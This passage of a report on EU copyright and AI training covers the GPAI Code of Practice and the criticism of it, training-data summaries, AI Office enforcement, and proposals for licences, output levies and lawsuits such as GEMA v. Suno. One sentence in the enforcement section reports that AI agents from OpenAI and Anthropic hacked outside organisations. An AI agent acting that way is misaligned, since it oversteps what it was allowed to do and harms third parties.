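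IU also complains that companies need not state whether they rely on Article 3 or Article 4. The Code's copyright chapter plainly assumes that providers rely on Article 4, but does not require them to identify the legal basis for each dataset. This matters because a company might train on a dataset that a research body compiled under Article 3, which allows no opt-out. The LAION rulings give this worry a practical basis.

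Richly called robots.txt outdated and warned that waiting for other standards could leave a gap of several years. A year later the Commission still had no agreed list of them. The Code preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", so a signatory can meet every commitment in the Code and still infringe copyright. Richly thought preserving this right was of little help, and the Hamburg appeal court's finding that a picture agency's terms were not machine-readable enough suggests she had a point.

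Measure 1.2 excludes only sites that a court or authority has already recognised as infringing, as IU notes. It also applies only to crawling, so a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books does not obviously break it. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed the Code's treatment of third-party datasets, saying it increased legal certainty and that providers were in principle exempt from responsibility for such datasets. That claim goes too far, because the Code leaves copyright law fully applicable to material that others have scraped. A company may therefore be liable for using such material even where Measure 1.2 does not apply.

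IU's remaining objections are partly right. The copyright policy must incorporate all the measures in the chapter, so it does have minimum content, contrary to what IU says. But IU is right that companies can keep the policy private, which makes it hard for outsiders to detect breaches of it. A signatory that ignored complaints would break Measure 1.5, although IU says companies can ignore them without consequences. However, the measure sets no deadline, gives the complainant no right to an answer about a particular song, and covers breaches of the Code rather than breaches of copyright.

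IU had also pointed to the lack of a formal way to complain to the AI Office. One now exists, and any person or company can use it to report suspected violations within the Office's remit, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Finally, IU objects to how the Code was drafted. By its figures, more than 1,400 people took part, an average of about 255 attended each working-group meeting, and only about 6 percent of participants explicitly represented rightholders. It adds that roughly a third came as "individual experts" who did not have to disclose their ties, and that AI companies had separate meetings with the chairs while rightholders were refused comparable ones. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General-Purpose AI Models* also gives the total of over 1,400, but IU cites no source for the rest. The 6 percent is hard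 to interpret, because the Code also covers model safety and technical documentation, where one would expect few rightholders. The separate meetings are a more serious charge, since they may have given companies a chance to shape the text when rightholders had no such chance.

### Who signed, and why others did not

Bitkom found the Code simpler than earlier drafts but still too bureaucratic, citing the documentation of rightholders' complaints as an example. Measure 1.5 does not explicitly require companies to keep records, although a company would need some to show that it had handled complaints properly. Elon Musk's company xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" and signed only the safety chapter, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

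The Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance. In its reply to Parliament, the Commission defended the Code as a flexible instrument that it intends to update with experience. Companies object to the effort the Code requires, and IU objects to its results. A rule can easily be both burdensome and ineffective, so complaints from both sides do not show that the Code strikes the right balance.

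Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the first signatures in summer 2025. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, with xAI listed separately. It did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, or Suno and Udio, the music generators that Hornschuh named in Brussels. A model that makes only music may not count as general-purpose under the Act. The Code may therefore have the least effect on the products that compete directly with composers.

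### What the summaries disclose

Signing the Code of Practice did not ensure that companies published training-data summaries promptly. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

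Providers published many of the training-data summaries shortly before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August and thought about 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and C-minus to D for usefulness. Two of its researchers, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), developed the grading scheme because the Commission had offered no way to assess quality, so the grades reflect the group's own view of what counts as useful.

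Its factual findings are harder to dismiss. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody can look up which pages it contained. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, and a site operator who does not know a crawler's name cannot block it individually in robots.txt. The group found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and has since extended its review to 64 summaries.

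IU had attacked the rules for demanding too little, but in August 2026 companies were not meeting even those demands. Brandt could not tell from the published summaries whether a company had scraped the lyrics site, which a complete domain list would at least have shown her.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with the copyright rules. The Commission had approached those that had published no training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company does not reply, the Commission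 can issue a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

This is more than IU expected of the Code in July 2025, and it came within a month of the powers taking effect. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". No copyright fine appears to have followed by early December. The first real test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations.

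Even strict enforcement would not give Hornschuh everything he asked for. The AI Office can make a company complete its summary or improve its copyright policy, but it will not check whether the company used a particular work. It also will not decide individual copyright disputes, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. National courts decide those, and the rightholder has to prove that the company used the work.

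## Who should be paid, and how: licences, levies and lawsuits

Even if Jana Brandt could prove that a company had trained on her song, she might get nothing. If the text and data mining (TDM) exception applies, companies do not have to pay to copy works whose rights holders have not opted out. Hornschuh thinks they still owe creators money, and his reasons are mainly economic.

### Hornschuh's case for payment

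In an essay for Initiative Urheberrecht's *IU Mag #10* (2025), Hornschuh starts from how authors earn a living. Actors and musicians usually get part of their pay for time worked, but copyright law gives a composer no such claim. If a score takes her six months instead of two, that is her loss, even if someone commissioned it. She earns money when people use the finished work, and she can charge them only because she can refuse permission. Hornschuh takes this last point from the constitutional lawyer Udo di Fabio, who has written a study on the subject for GEMA.

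On this account, creators lose income twice, first when AI companies use their works without paying, and again when customers buy the companies' AI-generated music instead of theirs.

In 2023, Hornschuh demanded high and long-lasting payment on the grounds that training is permanent. The long-lasting part is easier to defend. A company keeps earning from a trained model, so it could reasonably keep paying, as a broadcaster does each time it plays a song. High payment is harder to justify, because the permanence of a use does not determine its value, and one song probably adds very little to a model trained on millions. In its February 2026 statement to the German parliament, Initiative Urheberrecht (IU) starts from the same premise but makes a more limited demand for prompt payment for past training, because limitation periods are running.

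The essay ends with the line "Kunst braucht keine KI. Doch KI braucht Kunst" ("Art needs no AI. But AI needs art"). Hornschuh writes that there is now "100 percent demand" for cultural goods, since companies want everything online as training data. But companies take everything because it costs them almost nothing, so their taking it does not show that they would pay for all of it. Their dependence on creators as a group also doesn't help any one creator, because a model trained without Brandt's song would be just as good. That dependence is therefore a better argument for collective bargaining than for individual licences.

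### Do models need new human work?

Hornschuh told the European Parliament in February 2026 that companies must keep feeding their models human-made material or risk "model collapse", in which "the AI gets dumb". Ilia Shumailov and colleagues produced this effect in experiments, reporting in *Nature* in 2024 that language models deteriorate over several generations when each one trains on text from the one before, with rare material disappearing first. But the generated text in those experiments replaced most or all of the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept the original data and added generated text to it, and the error stopped growing.

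AI companies can do the same, because they already have the human works. Model collapse therefore gives them a reason to keep old data and filter new data, but only a modest reason to pay composers. New human work still matters where older material cannot supply the content, most obviously in news, so journalists probably have more bargaining power here than composers like Hornschuh.

### Does AI output take creators' income?

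There is better evidence for this premise, but it is patchy. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance platform Upwork after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in exposed occupations such as copy-editing got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less, compared with freelancers in less exposed ones. These early effects are fairly small. Initiative Urheberrecht also cites translators who report that clients now offer them machine translations to correct, under different types of contract.

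Campaigners often cite a 2024 forecast that 27 percent of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028. The consultancy Goldmedia made it for GEMA and its French counterpart SACEM, which both have an interest in the result. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that about a third of its daily uploads were entirely AI-generated, but that these drew only about 0.5 percent of streams. Streaming figures are weak evidence about background music for films, advertisements and games, though, which is closer to what Hornschuh writes. A producer of such works can switch to AI-generated music without the audience noticing.

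Hornschuh is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody has measured its size well. Displacement alone also doesn't create a claim, since a cheaper composer can take Brandt's customers without owing her anything. Her claim needs both parts of Hornschuh's argument, that the company competes with her and that it used her work to do so.

### From a demand to a programme

In September 2024 Hornschuh had not decided whether to charge a fee for training (the input), for generating content (the output), or for both. "We may tackle the input or the output, or both of them," he said. "We'll find out." A fee on output would apply whether or not anyone could recognise a particular work in it.

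IU published a fuller plan, the "three-pillar model", in June 2025. The lawyer Sabine Richly wrote it, and Hornschuh endorsed it publicly. The pillars are regulation, implementation and litigation. Richly's options for regulation include a clarification that TDM does not cover AI training, an exception limited to scientific research, and a right to payment added to Section 44b. Implementation means making the AI Act's duties work in practice. Litigation means well-prepared test cases, with associations and litigation funders sharing the costs. Richly also reports that some creators' groups, unlike others, oppose payment schemes set by statute because they think AI companies would get legal certainty and authors would get too little.

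In that paper a working opt-out was still the basis for payment for as long as most lawyers thought the exception applied. By February 2026 IU wanted to replace it. The statement to parliament, which Hornschuh did not sign, has seven main demands:

- **Opt-in:** no training on protected works without consent or a licence.
- **A training right:** a separate right covering AI training, or an equivalent, so that it is clear what a company has to license.
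- **Output remuneration:** a payment for generated content on top of licence fees.
- **Past training:** payment for earlier use, including use before the German reform of 2021.
- **A presumption of use:** once there is some indication that a company used a work, the company has to prove that it did not.
- **Staged disclosure:** auditable reports, then confidential disclosure in court, then penalties for refusal.
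- **Collective lawsuits:** claims brought by associations, with funds to pay for them.

The first demand has a legal problem, because Article 4 of the 2019 directive requires member states to have the TDM exception. If the exception covers training, as the Advocate General thinks, the German parliament cannot introduce an opt-in on its own. In Brussels that month, Hornschuh addressed the legislature that can change this, asking for the exception to be removed from the directive. But taken literally, his proposal would also make companies license works for analysis that generates no new content, such as counting how often newspapers mention a product.

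An opt-in could also put European developers at a disadvantage. A company training in Paris would have to license every protected work, while a competitor training in California would not, unless the EU attached conditions to selling the finished model in Europe. IU replies that licences would give developers legal certainty and make Europe less dependent on foreign companies. That is plausible for music, where a few organisations control much of the repertoire, but less so for text from millions of websites.

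### How the presumption would work

IU takes the presumption of use from a French Senate bill of 12 December 2025. Suppose Brandt asks a music generator for a sad song about a ferry, and the result contains most of her chorus. She sues, and the company replies that many choruses sound alike and that she cannot show her recording was in its dataset. Under the ordinary rules, she has to prove that it was and loses if the judge is left in doubt, but the records that could prove it are on the company's servers.

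With the presumption, she would only need evidence that made use plausible, such as the similar chorus and an expert's opinion that coincidence is unlikely. The judge would then assume the company had used the song unless the company proved otherwise. Brandt would lose if complete training records showed that the song was not in the training data, but she would win on this point if the company had kept no records or refused to produce them.

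She would not yet have won the case, because the company could still rely on the TDM exception and argue that it had lawful access and that no valid opt-out applied. The presumption therefore helps most when combined with an opt-in or a right to payment.

Much also depends on what counts as an indication. IU counts documented crawling, so a server log of the company's crawler visiting the lyrics site might be enough. That would help creators whose work a model never reproduces. But crawlers visit most of the open web, so companies could face the presumption for millions of works, and only complete, searchable records would rebut it. IU argues that professional developers need such records anyway. Large companies could probably produce them, but a small European company that trained on someone else's dataset might not be able to.

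### What lawsuits and licences have produced

GEMA's victory over Suno in July 2026 goes further than its win against OpenAI. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements that the Munich Regional Court found: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the output. The songs included "Atemlos" and "Forever Young".

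Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, a report by the news agency dpa, explains how a German court could rule on AI training in the US. The judges interpreted a special rule for collecting societies as allowing GEMA to sue where one infringement took place and add infringements from elsewhere. The court then rejected Suno's fair use defence under US law, partly because Suno had circumvented download protection and used the music commercially. Brandt could not use the collecting-society rule if she sued alone, which supports IU's argument for collective action but also makes creators more dependent on GEMA.

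Suno has to disclose profits and is liable for damages, but the court has not yet set the amount of damages, according to *KI-Urteil*. Suno said in July that it was considering an appeal.

The largest known sum comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case about books. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or roughly 3,000 dollars for each of about 480,000 titles, and a judge gave preliminary approval that September. IU cites the case as evidence that companies train on illegal sources on a large scale. Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate libraries, but the judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use, so the settlement is compensation for piracy and not a licence fee for training. US law also allows damages of up to 150,000 dollars per work for wilful infringement. German courts have no such scale and often award what a licence would have cost, so European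 creators should not expect similar sums from their own courts.

GEMA is suing to get companies to buy licences. Under the licensing model it presented in September 2024, providers of music generators would pay 30 percent of their net revenue. In June 2025 IU wrote that the licence offers from GEMA and two other German collecting societies had not yet succeeded commercially. Companies have little reason to buy a licence if they think the law already lets them train for free.

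AI companies do sign individual deals with large rightholders. *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) mentions Warner Music's agreement with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio. In *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, the copyright scholar Senftleben (2026) sees a clear trend towards such deals and thinks the opt-out encourages it, because a rightholder who opts out has something to sell. The opt-out may therefore work quite well for Universal, even though it fails Brandt. A deal does not guarantee that authors are paid, however. Richly complains that specialist publishers have licensed books and articles to AI companies without asking the authors or giving them a share. Hornschuh wants a "licence market" for European training data, but it would need rules on how publishers and labels share the proceeds with creators.

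### The Voss report

The first political response came from Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament. His draft report of July 2025 rejected the use of the TDM exception for generative AI and called for payment, full transparency and a presumption of use. These demands were close to those of Initiative Urheberrecht, which welcomed the draft in *Approval with reservations* (2025). But it objected that the draft promoted AI at the expense of protected rights, dealt poorly with past infringements, burdened rightholders with compulsory central registration, lacked enforceable rules for training abroad, and seemed to sacrifice some rights altogether.

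The legal affairs committee approved a revised version on 28 January 2026. IU understood it to call for companies to respect opt-outs everywhere and for incentives to create a licence market. Two weeks later, Hornschuh urged members to support it in the same speech in which he asked for the TDM exception to be removed. Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March, according to medianet's *Konferenz zu Urheberrecht und KI in Wien* (2026). The resolution puts political pressure on the Commission but does not change the law.

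According to Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, Germany and 14 other member states, including France, Poland and Spain, also asked the Commission on 20 November to propose legislation soon. A Commission package that covers copyright is planned for the second quarter of 2027.

### Germany's plan to charge for output

At IU's conference in November 2025, the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that lawmakers would have to discuss changes if the licence market did not noticeably pick up (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2025). She went further at the next conference, on 9 November 2026, where she outlined a payment for AI output. Dpa reported on 27 November that the government had put the idea to the Commission. *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the plan in detail, although the government has not published its paper.

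Hubig draws on the Suno case. The Munich court applied US law to the training because it took place in the United States, so a European rule that covered only training would miss training done abroad. But when a system generates a song for a user in Germany, EU law applies no matter where the company trained the model. The plan therefore removes much of the incentive to move training abroad.

| Issue | IU, February 2026 | German government, November 2026 |
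|---|---|---|
| Training | Consent or licence required | Permitted unless the rightholder objects; objections easier to make and check |
| Output | Payment in addition to licence fees | Payment for generating content that competes with human works |
| Who receives the output payment | Creators, through a mix of schemes | Only rightholders who let companies train on their works for free |
| Proof | Presumption of use | Providers show that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained |
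| Past training | Payment owed | No provision reported |

The plan fits what Hornschuh said in February 2026, when he expected future revenue to come "at the output level". Payments would also continue for as long as people use the model. But IU had insisted that payment must not replace consent and that companies should pay for both input and output. Under the German plan, a creator gives up the training fee to get the output fee. If she objects to training, she has to negotiate a licence herself, and AI companies are unlikely to negotiate with Brandt.

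This condition is hard to reconcile with the reason for the payment. If companies owe money because their output competes with human works, that output competes with Brandt's songs whether or not she objected to training. The condition does give rightholders a reason to leave their works available to developers, which may be its purpose.

Hornschuh does not appear to have commented publicly on the plan by early December. He helped organise the conference where Hubig outlined it, according to *KI Newsletter #31* (2026) from the photographers' association FREELENS. His earlier statements suggest that he would welcome the output payment and object to free training.

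The government itself warns that new rules could make foundation models more expensive or less available in Europe. Providers would probably pass the cost on to customers, including creators who use AI tools. Nobody has yet defined "competing" content. A generated pop song clearly competes with human work, but it is much less clear whether a list of software tests does.

### Who would get the money

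Collecting societies would distribute the payments and deduct their administrative costs. They also promoted the idea early. Robert Staats is an executive director of the writers' society VG Wort. *KI Regelungsansätze* (Staats, 2025), his slides for IU's 2025 conference, discusses rules for both input and output and proposes an output payment that would not depend on recognising a work. He described this as his personal opinion. GEMA asked parliament in February 2026 to include output in any payment scheme. Cornelißen finds no proof that the government took the idea from them, but notes that they would benefit. Hornschuh's seat on GEMA's supervisory board matters more here than in the dispute over TDM, because a levy would bring GEMA money even if creators' individual shares were small.

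Those shares could easily be small. If the levy raised 100 million euros a year, the societies kept 10 percent, and the rest went equally to the 140,000 people IU says it represents, each would get about 640 euros a year. Many more people would have a claim, including creators in other countries, so each share would be smaller unless the levy raised far more.

An equal split would also conflict with Hornschuh's 2024 request for payment "ideally based on the usage of their respective works". With an output levy, nobody would know which works contributed to a given song, so the societies would need a substitute measure such as radio play. Most of the money would then go to the writers of hits, although the composers of background music may be losing more work to AI.

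In some industries the money might never reach the creators. BFS's *Stellungnahme Urheber im Bereich Film zur DIW Econ-Studie im Auftrag des BMJV* (2026) calls for film authors to have their own direct claim to AI payments, alongside any licences, because of German law's special provisions on rights in films. It cites the private copying levy, a charge on devices and storage media, as an established way of paying authors. That levy shows that Germany can collect and distribute money without tracing every copy. But collecting societies can survey what people copy, and a generated song doesn't come with a list of the works behind it.
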